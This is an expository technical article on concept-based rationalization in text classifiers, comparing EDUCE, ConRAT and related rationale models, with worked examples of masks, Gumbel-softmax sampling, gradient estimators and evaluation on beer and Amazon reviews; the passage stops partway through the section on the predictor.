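# Concept-based rationalization: explaining document predictions as sums of learned text concepts

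## Rationales, concepts and the additive form of explanation

Concept-based rationalization is a technique for building text classifiers that explain their own predictions. The classifier selects several short passages from a document, assigns each to a learned category of content (the aroma of a beer, say), and adds up the contributions of these categories to produce its output. The explanation is part of the computation, whereas many other methods analyse a finished model from outside. Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019) of Facebook AI Research built a model of this kind for text in *EDUCE*. Antognini and Faltings (2021) of the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne followed with ConRAT in *Rationalization through Concepts*. They knew of no earlier model of this kind for text except EDUCE.

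Both models explain their predictions by highlighting words in the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts highlights as one of three common forms of explanation for language models, alongside free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. Recent research has moved towards the latter two, but highlights remain attractive because a reader can check them against the document.

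A review from the rating site BeerAdvocate shows why one highlight may be too few. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) reprints the six-sentence review, which gives a beer named Partridge in a Pear Tree 4.5 out of 5 for smell and feel, and 4 for look, taste and overall. One sentence describes a dark brown beer with a tan head, the next praises an aroma of plum, raisin and vanilla, and a third reports a medium thick body with low carbonation. Two sentences discuss the taste, and the last calls the beer "a nice quad" (a quadrupel, a style of strong ale).

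Suppose a classifier predicts that the overall rating is positive and has to justify this with one passage. The last sentence supports the prediction but only restates the verdict. The sentence on aroma gives an actual reason but leaves out the taste, the body and the look. Highlighting the first five sentences includes these reasons, but doesn't show which words concern which aspect or how much each aspect contributed to the prediction. A single highlight also can't distinguish aspects that lower the rating from those that raise it, as in McAuley and colleagues' example of a beer with "stale hops, but a velvety body". In *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems*, Antognini (2022) makes this the main objection to earlier models, arguing that useful reasons have several facets, which support an outcome to different degrees.

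### Selecting words, then predicting

The earlier models go back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), whose method later papers call RNP. The paper defines a rationale as a short selection of words from the input that is enough on its own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. The method uses two neural networks in sequence. The generator processes the whole review and gives every word a probability of selection. Sampling from these probabilities yields a mask, a vector with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other word. The predictor (which Lei and colleagues call the encoder) receives only the selected words and outputs the rating.

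The training data consist of reviews and their ratings, with no indication of which words are the right ones. For a single rating $y$, a prediction $\tilde{y}$ and a mask $z$ with entries $z_t$, the cost of one selection is

$$(\tilde{y}-y)^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The other two form a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss to give the solution a desired property. One penalises each selected word, and the other penalises each switch between selected and unselected words. If the generator selects four of eight words, the mask 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 contains two switches, while 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 contains seven. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$ for selecting beer rationales, so the penalty is $8\lambda_1$ for the connected phrase and $18\lambda_1$ for the scattered words. Since a sampled mask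 has no ordinary gradient, training draws a few masks per review and shifts the generator's probabilities towards those with lower loss.

This procedure amounts to a criterion from information theory. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (2022) defines mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. With $Z$ for the selected words and $Y$ for the label,

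$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y|Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label before reading anything and $H(Y|Z)$ is what remains after reading the selection. The data fix $H(Y)$, so only the second term can change. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, use the fact that $H(Y|Z)$ is also the lowest average cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, that any predictor can reach from $Z$. A generator that makes the predictor's loss smaller therefore makes the mutual information larger. For the squared error of the 2016 model the correspondence is looser. For classifiers such as ConRAT it holds as long as the predictor is flexible enough.

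Maximising mutual information can fail to single out the passage that describes what was scored, which matters a good deal for beer reviews. Chang and colleagues construct a case in which a model must explain a positive score for smell, and the passage on smell, the passage on palate (how the beer feels in the mouth) and the overall summary each agree with that score 90% of the time. If half the labels are positive, $H(Y)$ is one bit. Each passage leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information. The three tie, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer the passage on smell, although only that passage describes what the reviewer was scoring. The overall rating probably has a similar problem, because the sentence that best predicts the verdict is often the one that repeats it.

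Researchers have tried to repair the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion in several ways. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference* adds copies of reviews to the data with the relevant passage rewritten, the label reversed and the remaining text unchanged, which makes the remaining text less informative about the label. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) still describes MMI as the most widely used criterion for extracting rationales, and proposes a replacement that treats misleading correlations as noise. On six datasets, this replacement improved the overlap with human rationales by up to 10.4% over recent variants of MMI. These repairs aim to improve a single selection of text, while concept-based models keep the MMI criterion and change the form of the explanation.

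### Several snippets and one sum

A concept-based model has a fixed number $K$ of concept slots. For each slot it chooses one snippet, a run of consecutive words, and each slot is meant to hold the same concept in every document. In ConRAT the prediction then takes the form

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,\alpha_k\,P(x_k)\Big).$$

Here $x_k$ is the snippet in slot $k$, and $P(x_k)$ is a list of logits, one per class, computed from that snippet alone. The presence score $s_k$ is 1 if the document expresses the concept and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_k$ is a learned weight for the slot. The softmax function turns the summed logits into probabilities.

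Three components compute these quantities. The generator chooses the snippets. The selector sets the presence scores, which are needed because the generator returns a snippet for every slot, even in a review that never mentions the aroma. The predictor turns the remaining snippets into class scores and adds them. The product $s_k\alpha_k P(x_k)$ is the contribution of concept $k$, so the explanation can show separately how much the aroma raised the score and how much the thin body lowered it. With $K=1$ the sum has a single term, and Antognini and Faltings note that ConRAT then becomes a special case of a rationale model.

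EDUCE has the same three components but passes less information to the last one. It predicts from the presence scores alone, each of which is 0 or 1, so a concept that is present adds the same amount in every document. ConRAT's predictor processes the words of each snippet again, so the aroma concept can raise the predicted rating in one review and lower it in another.

The concepts have no names when training ends. A person names them by reading the phrases the model selects, as Bouchacourt and Denoyer illustrate with news articles. For one slot, the model selects "the government said" in one article and "made official what" in another, and a person who reads the two together might call the concept politics. For a different slot, it selects a phrase about retail sales bouncing back, which suggests the economy. The model has only the slot numbers and the weights connecting them to classes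 such as Business.

A concept is a family of snippets that the model learns because it helps to predict a label. This distinguishes concepts from the topics in topic modelling, an older technique for finding themes in a collection of texts. The best-known topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, represents a document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. It fits both to account for the words in the documents, without using labels. Beer reviewers, for example, often record the glass they used and the date on the bottle. These remarks fill a fair amount of text, so a topic for them improves a topic model's fit, but giving them a concept would help little unless they happened to predict the rating. McAuley and colleagues also object that the topics such models find are frequently hard to interpret and do not match the aspects that people rate.

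### Requirements for a learned concept

A slot's content can predict the label well and still be unintelligible. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) generalised linear regression to sums over learned concepts and proposed three criteria that they considered a reasonable minimum for such concepts. Fidelity means that describing an input by its concepts preserves the relevant information. Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts suffice to represent an input. Grounding means that a person can see at once what a concept stands for.

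Their own experiments with learned concepts used images, and they secured fidelity by training the concepts so that a second network could reconstruct the image from them. Antognini and Faltings adopt the three requirements for text but interpret them differently. For fidelity they rely mainly on the prediction loss, which is a much weaker constraint than reconstruction because the snippets need only suffice for the label. They concede that it does not prevent the model from picking up spurious correlations. For diversity they add two penalties to the loss. They argue that the model achieves grounding by selecting consecutive words, since people can read a phrase more easily than scattered words.

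Ten consecutive words are readable in any one review, but a slot that holds aroma in one review and bottle size in the next has no meaning that a person could name. Slots therefore need to be both distinct and coherent. Distinctness means that different slots pick different words and different content. Coherence means that one slot picks the same kind of content in every document. A model can have distinct slots that are not coherent, for instance when its five snippets never overlap but switch slots from review to review.

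### Plausibility and faithfulness

A snippet may look right to a reader and still misrepresent how the model reached its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Many earlier papers conflated the two. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a predicted risk of reoffending because the stated reasons seem sound.

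An explanation can also be useful without showing how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights are random. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning how much an explanation helps people with a task, as a third quality alongside the other two.

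Two of their guidelines bear directly on rationale models. The first is that human judgement, including labels collected in advance, can measure only plausibility. An annotator knows which sentence a sensible reader would point to, but not which words the network used. If a model relied on a bad shortcut, a faithful explanation of it should score poorly against such labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) likewise scores plausibility by overlap with human annotations and faithfulness by whether the highlighted words influence the prediction.

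The other guideline is to test the claim that a model is interpretable by design like any other claim. Antognini and Faltings call ConRAT's masks faithful by definition, and Antognini explains that this is because words outside the selection cannot contribute to the final prediction. This is an advantage over highlights computed after the prediction, but it holds only for the predictor. The generator processes the entire document before selecting snippets, so words that appear in no snippet can still affect which snippets it chooses. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful.

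### The reviews and the scores

The main test data are beer reviews from BeerAdvocate. Stanford SNAP's *web BeerAdvocate* page lists 1,586,259 reviews of 66,051 beers, written between January 1998 and November 2011. Each review has a text and ratings for appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. According to Stanford's *Web data* entry, the reviews are no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request. This makes the published experiments harder to repeat.

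About a thousand of these reviews have labels giving the aspect each sentence discusses. McAuley and colleagues first collected labels from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who matched the researchers' own labels in only about 30% of cases, hardly better than chance. They then hired two people who could answer simple questions about beer. The two labelled the same 1,000 reviews independently, in roughly 40 hours of work, and reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lei and colleagues, and later Antognini and Faltings, report 994 annotated reviews. Informed readers therefore agree very well on beer aspects, so a model's disagreement with the labels is hard to blame on the annotators.

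The ratings are strongly correlated, by 63.5% on average between pairs of aspects and by 79.1% between taste and the overall score. Lei and colleagues considered this too confusing for their model. To get less correlated data, they predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect where the prediction was worst. They left out taste because it was still too correlated with the overall score. On the three remaining aspects, between 80% and 96% of the words their generator selected were in sentences about the right aspect. Antognini and Faltings chose a harder setting. They sampled 60,000 reviews, half positive and half negative, without removing the correlations, tested on all five aspects, and gave ConRAT only the overall rating as a label. The precision figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

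Antognini and Faltings' second dataset consists of Amazon reviews of electronics, with much rougher annotations. They kept reviews in which the writer had listed advantages after "pros:" and disadvantages after "cons:". The first 50 tokens (words or punctuation marks) after "pros:" serve as the human rationale for a positive label, and the first 50 after "cons:" as the rationale for a negative one. The dataset has 24,000 reviews, again balanced, of which 471 are annotated. No annotator checked where a list ended, so if a reviewer made only two short complaints, the rationale will also include unrelated text. Unlike the beer reviews, these reviews have marked evidence on both sides of the same verdict.

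Three scores compare a model's selection with the annotation. Precision is the share of selected words that are in the annotation, recall is the share of annotated words that the model selected, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. In the review of Partridge in a Pear Tree, the sentence on aroma has 17 words. Suppose a model selects the ten-word snippet "low retention. Excellent aroma of dark fruit, plum, raisin and". The first two words belong to the previous sentence, and the other eight are in the aroma sentence.

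| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 of 10 selected words | 0.80 |
| Recall | 8 of 17 annotated words | 0.47 |
| F1 | 2 × 8 / (10 + 17) | 0.59 |

If the snippet had started two words later, precision would have been perfect, but recall would have been only 10/17, or 0.59, and F1 0.74. A fixed-length snippet cannot cover a sentence longer than itself, so its length limits recall even when the model selects the best snippet. In the Amazon reviews, likewise, a single 30-word snippet can recover at most 60% of a 50-word annotation.

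## How a model picks a text snippet for each concept

For each concept, ConRAT's generator chooses only the word at which the snippet starts. Antognini and Faltings fix the snippet length $\ell$ before training. They tried 5, 10 and 20 words for the beer reviews and used 30 for the longer Amazon reviews. The idea of selecting a snippet of preset length comes from Chang and colleagues, whose model picks one per document, while ConRAT picks $K$.

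### From scores to masks

A bidirectional recurrent network first processes the document from left to right and from right to left, so its representation of each word depends on the text on both sides. The generator then computes $K$ scores from the representation of each word $t$, one for each slot. The score $u_{k,t}$ measures how suitable position $t$ is as the start of the snippet in slot $k$. For a document of 12 words, a model with three slots computes 36 scores.

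During training the generator doesn't simply take the position with the highest score. It adds random noise to every score and takes the highest total:

$$t_k^* = \arg\max_t\,(u_{k,t} + g_{k,t}), \qquad g_{k,t} = -\log(-\log r_{k,t}),$$

where each $r_{k,t}$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this shape follows the Gumbel distribution. It has the convenient property that each position wins with exactly the probability that a softmax over the scores would give it, so the procedure is a way of drawing a sample. The noise makes the generator try positions other than its current favourite. Chang and colleagues leave it out and take the maximum directly.

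The mask for slot $k$ then covers the start word and the words after it:

$$M_{k,t} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_k^* \le t \le \min(t_k^*+\ell-1,\;T)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $T$ the number of words in the document. Multiplying the word vectors by the mask leaves the snippet and sets everything else to zero.

In an invented example with $K=3$ and $\ell=4$, the review is the 12 words "Pours hazy gold with white head smells of lemon body feels thin". The three sampled starts are positions 2, 7 and 10.

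| Slot | Start | Mask | Snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | hazy gold with white |
| 2 | 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 | smells of lemon body |
| 3 | 10 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | body feels thin |

The third snippet has only three words because the review ends there. The word "body" appears in two snippets because each slot samples its start independently and the masks themselves don't prevent overlap. The second snippet includes it because the remark about smell is one word shorter than $\ell$.

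### A gradient for a discrete choice

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. A sampled start position breaks this calculation. Suppose that in slot 2 the totals of score and noise are 2.0 at position 7, 1.3 at position 6 and 0.2 at position 10, with all others far lower. If 1.3 rises to 1.31, the start stays at 7, so the mask and the loss stay the same and the derivative is zero. Once the total at position 6 passes 2.0, the start jumps to 6, and at that point there is no finite derivative. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the same obstacle for any unit with a hard 0-or-1 output. ConRAT's predictor could still learn from whatever snippets it received, but the generator would never improve.

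The remedy begins with a smooth stand-in for the maximum, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, proposed:

$$q_{k,t} = \frac{\exp\big((u_{k,t}+g_{k,t})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp\big((u_{k,j}+g_{k,j})/\tau\big)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close these weights come to selecting a single position. With the totals above and $\tau=1$, positions 7, 6 and 10 receive weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02. Jang and colleagues point out that lowering the temperature makes the weights more like a real sample but also makes the gradients vary more. They recommend starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training. Antognini and Faltings tried two values, 1.0 and 1.5.

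If the predictor received these fractional weights, it would process 30% of one word and 90% of another, and a reader could no longer tell which words the prediction rests on. ConRAT therefore uses the hard choice to compute the prediction and the smooth weights only to compute the gradient. This is the straight-through technique, which Bengio and colleagues credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) writes it in one line. With $d_k$ for the vector that has a 1 at the sampled start and 0 elsewhere,

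$$\tilde d_k = [\,d_k - q_k\,]_{\text{stop}} + q_k .$$

In the forward calculation, $q_k$ cancels and leaves the hard vector $d_k$. The program treats the bracket as a constant when it takes derivatives, so only the derivative of $q_k$ remains in the backward calculation.

A convolution connects the start to the chunk. It slides a window of $\ell$ ones along the start vector and adds up what the window covers:

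$$M_{k,t} = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \tilde d_{k,t-j},$$

where terms before the first word count as zero. The sum looks only at position $t$ and the positions before it, which is why Chang and colleagues call the convolution causal. A single 1 at position 7 turns into ones at positions 7 to 10, exactly the mask in the table. Applied to the smooth weights, the same sum gives each word the total weight of all the starts whose chunk would include it. "Lemon", at position 9, gets 0.3 from a start at 6 and 0.6 from a start at 7.

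Suppose backpropagation through the predictor has produced a derivative of the loss for each entry of the slot's mask. A negative derivative means that including more of the corresponding word would lower the loss.

| | head (6) | smells (7) | of (8) | lemon (9) | body (10) | feels (11) | thin (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start weight $q$ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask from smooth weights | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
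| Derivative of the loss | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |

The convolution passes these values back to the start positions by adding them over each possible chunk. For generator parameters $\theta$, the gradient estimate for slot $k$ is

$$\hat g_{\text{ST}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigg(\sum_{j=t}^{\min(t+\ell-1,\,T)}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_{k,j}}\Bigg)\frac{\partial q_{k,t}}{\partial\theta}.$$

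The inner sum is −0.7 for a start at "head", −0.6 for "smells" and +0.4 for "body". Differentiating through the softmax with $\tau=1$ gives gradients of −0.051, −0.042 and +0.093 for the three scores. Gradient descent moves against these signs, so it raises the first two scores and lowers the third. The generator's scores for all three chunks are updated, although the predictor processed only one of them.

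The shortcut that saves computation also biases the gradient estimate. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) explains why for the basic straight-through estimator, which uses no Gumbel noise in the backward calculation. The exact gradient depends on how much the loss would change if the model made a different choice. The estimator instead extrapolates that change in a straight line from the slope at the choice the model made, which can be badly wrong because neural networks are nonlinear. Suppose the loss is $(m-0.4)^2$ for a single mask entry $m$. Including the word raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.36, but the slope at $m=0$ is −0.8, which suggests that including it would lower the loss. If the generator includes the word only a tenth of the time, the average estimate has the wrong sign, and taking more samples does not correct it.

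Less biased estimators exist, but they have higher variance. ReinMax, from 2023, averages the slopes at both choices instead of using one. In one of Wang and Bui's experiments, its estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. Wang and Bui's own variants reduce the variance but are somewhat more biased than ReinMax.

### EDUCE's start word and stop word

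Bouchacourt and Denoyer let the length of a snippet vary between 3 and 10 words. EDUCE's generator is also a bidirectional recurrent network, but it makes two choices for each concept. It samples a start word from a softmax over the document and then a stop word from a second softmax, in which every stop that would make the snippet too short or too long has probability zero. The probability of a snippet $s$ running from word $i$ to word $j$ of document $x$ for concept $c$ is

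$$p_\gamma(s\,|\,x,c) = p_{\text{start}}(w_i\,|\,x,c)\;p_{\text{stop}}(w_j\,|\,x,c,w_i),$$

where $\gamma$ stands for the generator's parameters. Question-answering models of the time found answers in a text in much the same way. In the 12-word review, a slot has 52 possible snippets under this scheme and 12 under ConRAT's. One of the 52 is "smells of lemon", which ConRAT cannot select with $\ell=4$.

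EDUCE trains these choices by reinforcement learning, with the loss as the signal. The expected loss is a sum over snippets of probability times loss, and the generator's parameters affect only the probabilities. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient is itself an average over samples:

$$\nabla_\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_\gamma}\big[(\mathcal{L}-b)\,\nabla_\gamma\log p_\gamma(s\,|\,x)\big].$$

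Here $s$ is the set of snippets, one per concept, and $b$ is a baseline. Bouchacourt and Denoyer use the average loss as the baseline. Without it, this is the gradient commonly known as REINFORCE, which Lei and colleagues use for their word-by-word selection.

A constant baseline $b$ changes the variance of the gradient estimate but not its average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so the term containing $b$ averages to zero. For example, a generator might pick snippet A or snippet B with equal probability, with losses of 1.0 and 1.2. The true derivative of the expected loss with respect to A's score is −0.05. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an estimate of +0.5 and sampling B gives −0.6. These average to −0.05, but each is at least ten times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign. With $b=1.1$, both samples give exactly −0.05.

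In real training with ten concepts, EDUCE makes twenty boundary choices per document, and all twenty share one value of $\mathcal{L}-b$. So a well-chosen snippet on aroma becomes less probable if the snippets in other slots are poor. Jang and colleagues note that this estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions. The straight-through gradient, in contrast, supplies a separate derivative for every word in every slot. Bouchacourt and Denoyer multiply the reinforcement term by a small weight, between 0.001 and 0.1 in their searches.

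EDUCE's gradient estimator is correct on average but noisy, while ConRAT's is less noisy but biased. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, biased estimators have mostly done better. Jang and colleagues trained a network to predict the lower half of a digit from the upper half through 20 ten-way choices. The test loss was 73.1 with the reinforcement-learning gradient, 61.8 with the original straight-through estimator and 59.7 with the Gumbel version that ConRAT uses. Bengio and colleagues classified digits with a network that switches parts of itself on and off. The error rate was 1.39% with the straight-through estimator and 1.89% with an unbiased estimator, which needed a learning rate 100 times smaller in the switching part.

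The evidence for text is weaker. Antognini and Faltings blame the reinforcement-learning gradient for the instability of two of the models they compared with ConRAT. EDUCE and ConRAT differ in so many other ways that comparing their scores reveals little about the choice of estimator. Even so, later rationale models have tended to use the biased methods. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* replaced REINFORCE with straight-through because straight-through is simpler, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still uses the Gumbel version. *SPECTRA* (2021) avoids sampling by computing the selection with a deterministic optimisation procedure that can enforce constraints on the selection's form.

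### Soft masks with a label for every target

Before ConRAT, Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019) introduced the Multi-Target Masker, a model that explains several ratings at once, in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*. For each word, the Masker spreads probability over the targets (aroma, palate and so on) and one extra class for words irrelevant to all of them, whereas ConRAT's generator spreads probability over the positions in the document for each slot. Because the Masker's probabilities for a word sum to 1, the targets compete for it.

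The Masker gives each word a probability for each aspect and for being irrelevant, so it can divide a word among several aspects. In the hotel review "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" is relevant to the room itself, its cleanliness and its location. With a mask of zeros and ones for each aspect, the word would have to be either repeated in full across aspects or assigned to just one. To predict an aspect's rating, the model multiplies each word's vector by the word's probability for that aspect and uses the weighted text. To display an explanation, it assigns each word to its most probable class, so the display can omit words that affected the prediction. For example, a word with probability 0.55 for irrelevant and 0.45 for aroma is not highlighted, although its vector, multiplied by 0.45, is used to predict the aroma rating.

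The design does not fix the length of a selection, so two penalties control it. The first compares the average probability that a word is relevant to any target with a preset share, 15% for beer reviews and 10% for hotel reviews. The second penalises changes in the distribution from one word to the next. Antognini and colleagues give the example of a beer review in which the highlighted aspect changes 3 times, compared with 56 for a model based on attention weights and trained without these penalties.

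The Masker needs a rating for every target, and those ratings determine which target each mask represents. If the masks for aroma and palate were swapped, the model would predict the aroma rating from text about palate, and the loss would normally rise. ConRAT has only the overall rating, so swapping two slots along with their weights leaves the loss unchanged. Antognini therefore presents ConRAT as a generalisation of the Masker to the case with only one label. *MARE* (2024) continues the Masker's line of work with a single model that extracts a rationale and makes a prediction for every aspect at once.

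### Fixed or free length

A fixed length makes the search much smaller. A slot in a 12-word document has 12 possible masks, while unrestricted selection of words allows 4,096. The model needs no penalties for length or continuity, and it can't end up selecting nothing or the whole review. A fixed length also makes comparisons fairer. Antognini and Faltings gave all the competing rationale models chunks of the same preset length, so none could gain precision by highlighting fewer words.

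A footnote in the ConRAT paper reports that early experiments without this restriction, using $K$ masks of free length with continuity penalties, produced far worse results, but it gives no figures. The researchers hypothesize that the model had too many constraints to satisfy when the target label was its only strong signal. Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when making a single selection instead of $K$. They describe soft penalties on length and continuity as flexible but hard to tune, with three weights to balance in their model. On beer reviews, their comparison models did much worse with soft penalties than with fixed chunks, though they suspected this was due to the high correlation between the aspects in their training data.

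Comparing ConRAT with the Masker helps to weigh these two explanations. The Masker does not fix the length of its selections, yet it learned coherent ones from beer reviews whose aspect ratings had an average correlation of 71.8%. Correlated ratings alone therefore do not prevent a model from learning selections of free length. Unlike ConRAT, the Masker has a label for each aspect, which fits Antognini and Faltings' hypothesis. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Masker's soft masks are also easier to train than masks of zeros and ones, and no experiment has varied the labels and the type of mask separately.

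The limitation of a fixed-length chunk is clearest when a review returns to an aspect. If other text separates two remarks about the taste, one slot can cover both only when the whole stretch fits into $\ell$ words, and the snippet then includes the text in between. If the stretch is longer, a second slot could take the other remark, but ConRAT's training penalties discourage two slots from holding the same concept, so the explanation would probably leave one remark out.

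Short remarks cause the opposite problem. One review that Antognini and Faltings reproduce devotes ten tokens to smell, counting punctuation: "smell: malted milk chocolate and hazelnuts; rather bready". With $\ell=10$, a snippet can match this passage exactly. With $\ell=20$, a snippet that starts in this passage takes at least half its tokens from the description of taste that follows. The predictor also uses these extra words, so a contribution that a reader attributes to the smell may partly come from the taste. In the 12-word example, the smell snippet includes either "head" or "body" regardless of what the generator learns.

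Some rationale models fix how much text to select but not where it appears. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference* selects a set percentage of the words, those with the highest scores, and uses a penalty to encourage them to be consecutive. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) describes the common approach of sampling a separate 0 or 1 for every word, with a penalty that pushes the selected share towards a preset level. Either method could highlight both remarks about taste, and the amount of text selected would adapt to the document's length. However, both methods make only one selection per document. With $K$ slots, each slot would need its own control over length and continuity, which is close to the variant that failed in ConRAT's early experiments.

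EDUCE departs less from the fixed length, using chunks that vary in size. A chunk can shrink to fit a short remark, but each slot still gets only one run of words, and the model can still end it in an awkward place. Its published snippets from beer reviews include the clean phrase "beautiful golden-amber color", but also "creamy and a" and "proud head has settled . nothing".

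## How the model decides which concepts are present and adds up their contributions

ConRAT's selector decides which of the generator's snippets count towards the prediction.

### From snippet to presence score

The selector first condenses each snippet into one vector. It does this with attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes itself. With $v_t$ for the vector of word $t$ and $e_{k,t}$ for a learned score of the word's importance, the concept vector is

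$$H_k = \sum_{t:\,M_{k,t}=1} a_{k,t}\,v_t, \qquad a_{k,t} = \frac{\exp(e_{k,t})}{\sum_{j:\,M_{k,j}=1}\exp(e_{k,j})}.$$

Both sums cover only the words inside the snippet. For "smells of lemon body", from the 12-word review, the weights might be 0.3, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.05. The vector would then mostly reflect "lemon" and "smells" and barely reflect the stray word "body". The selector also contains a convolutional network, whose filters combine 3, 5 or 7 neighbouring words. Antognini and Faltings don't specify whether these filters run before or after masking. If they run before masking, the vector can also reflect up to three words on either side of the snippet.

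The selector then takes the dot product of $H_k$ with a learned weight vector and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, which gives a probability $\pi_k$ that the concept is present. Drawing a 0 or 1 from this probability would block the gradient, just as sampling a start position does. ConRAT therefore uses a relaxed Bernoulli distribution, the two-outcome version of the Gumbel-softmax:

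$$\tilde s_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} + \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right]\right),$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is again a temperature. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) gives the property that makes this useful: at any temperature, the value exceeds 0.5 with probability exactly $\pi_k$. If $\pi_k=0.8$ and $\tau=1$, then $r=0.3$ gives 0.63, which rounds to 1, and $r=0.1$ gives 0.31, which rounds to 0. Every $r$ above 0.2 rounds to 1, which is 80% of draws.

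Antognini and Faltings define the presence score as 0 or 1, but their equation doesn't show the rounding. Presumably they use the straight-through technique here too. Without rounding, many concepts would be weakened rather than removed at the temperatures they tried, 1.0 and 1.5. When $\pi_k=0.5$, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at $\tau=1$, and values near the middle are the most likely at $\tau=1.5$. *The Concrete Distribution* gives 1 as a cautious upper limit on the temperature for this reason.

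EDUCE's selector is simpler. It averages the word vectors of a snippet with equal weights, so "body" would count as much as "lemon". For each concept, it then takes the dot product of this average with the concept's weight vector, applies a sigmoid and samples a 0 or 1. Bouchacourt and Denoyer train this step with the straight-through estimator but use reinforcement learning to choose the snippets.

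Neither model has labels for which concepts a document contains. ConRAT learns presence scores only from their effect on the prediction. The two penalties that keep the concepts distinct deliberately leave out the scores, because a model could otherwise satisfy the penalties by keeping a single concept. A score of 1 therefore means that including the snippet tended to help the prediction. If a reviewer mentions in passing that a beer smells of malt, the selector may give the aroma a 0 because the remark does little to predict the rating. An off-topic but predictive snippet in the aroma slot, such as "will buy again", could get a 1.

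### What the selector contributes

Antognini and Faltings tested the selector by fixing every presence score at 1. They used five concepts and ten-word snippets on the beer reviews.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With selector | 89.64 | 47.60 | 19.23 | 26.90 |
| Every concept present | 89.74 | 43.13 | 14.95 | 21.42 |

Accuracy differed by 5 of the 5,000 test reviews, but agreement with the human annotations, measured by F1, fell by a fifth. Recall also fell, so the generator must have learned to pick worse snippets, assuming the scoring covers every annotated passage in both versions. If the snippets had stayed the same, forcing all concepts to be present could have added correct words but not removed any.

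Antognini and Faltings note that people write about the topics they care about, so a model that has to use every slot also trains on irrelevant text. If a review never mentions aroma but the aroma slot has to contribute, training rewards the generator for filling it with other text that predicts the rating, such as part of the verdict. Over many reviews, this would make it less clear what the slot represents. The selector allows the model to leave the slot out of the prediction.

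Antognini and Faltings report one figure per version, with no spread over repeated runs, so some of the difference could be chance. They also don't compare the presence scores with the annotations, even though the annotations show which aspects each review discusses. The ablation suggests that the selector helps training, but it doesn't establish that a score of 0 means the topic is missing.

For ConRAT's main beer results, Antognini and Faltings trained ten concepts and kept the five that overlapped least. They set the presence scores of those five to 1 and the rest to 0 in every review, overriding the selector. The pruned model therefore uses the same five concepts whether or not a review mentions the aroma.

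### Adding up the contributions

The predictor starts from the words of the present snippets:

$$C_k = s_k\,M_k \odot X.$$

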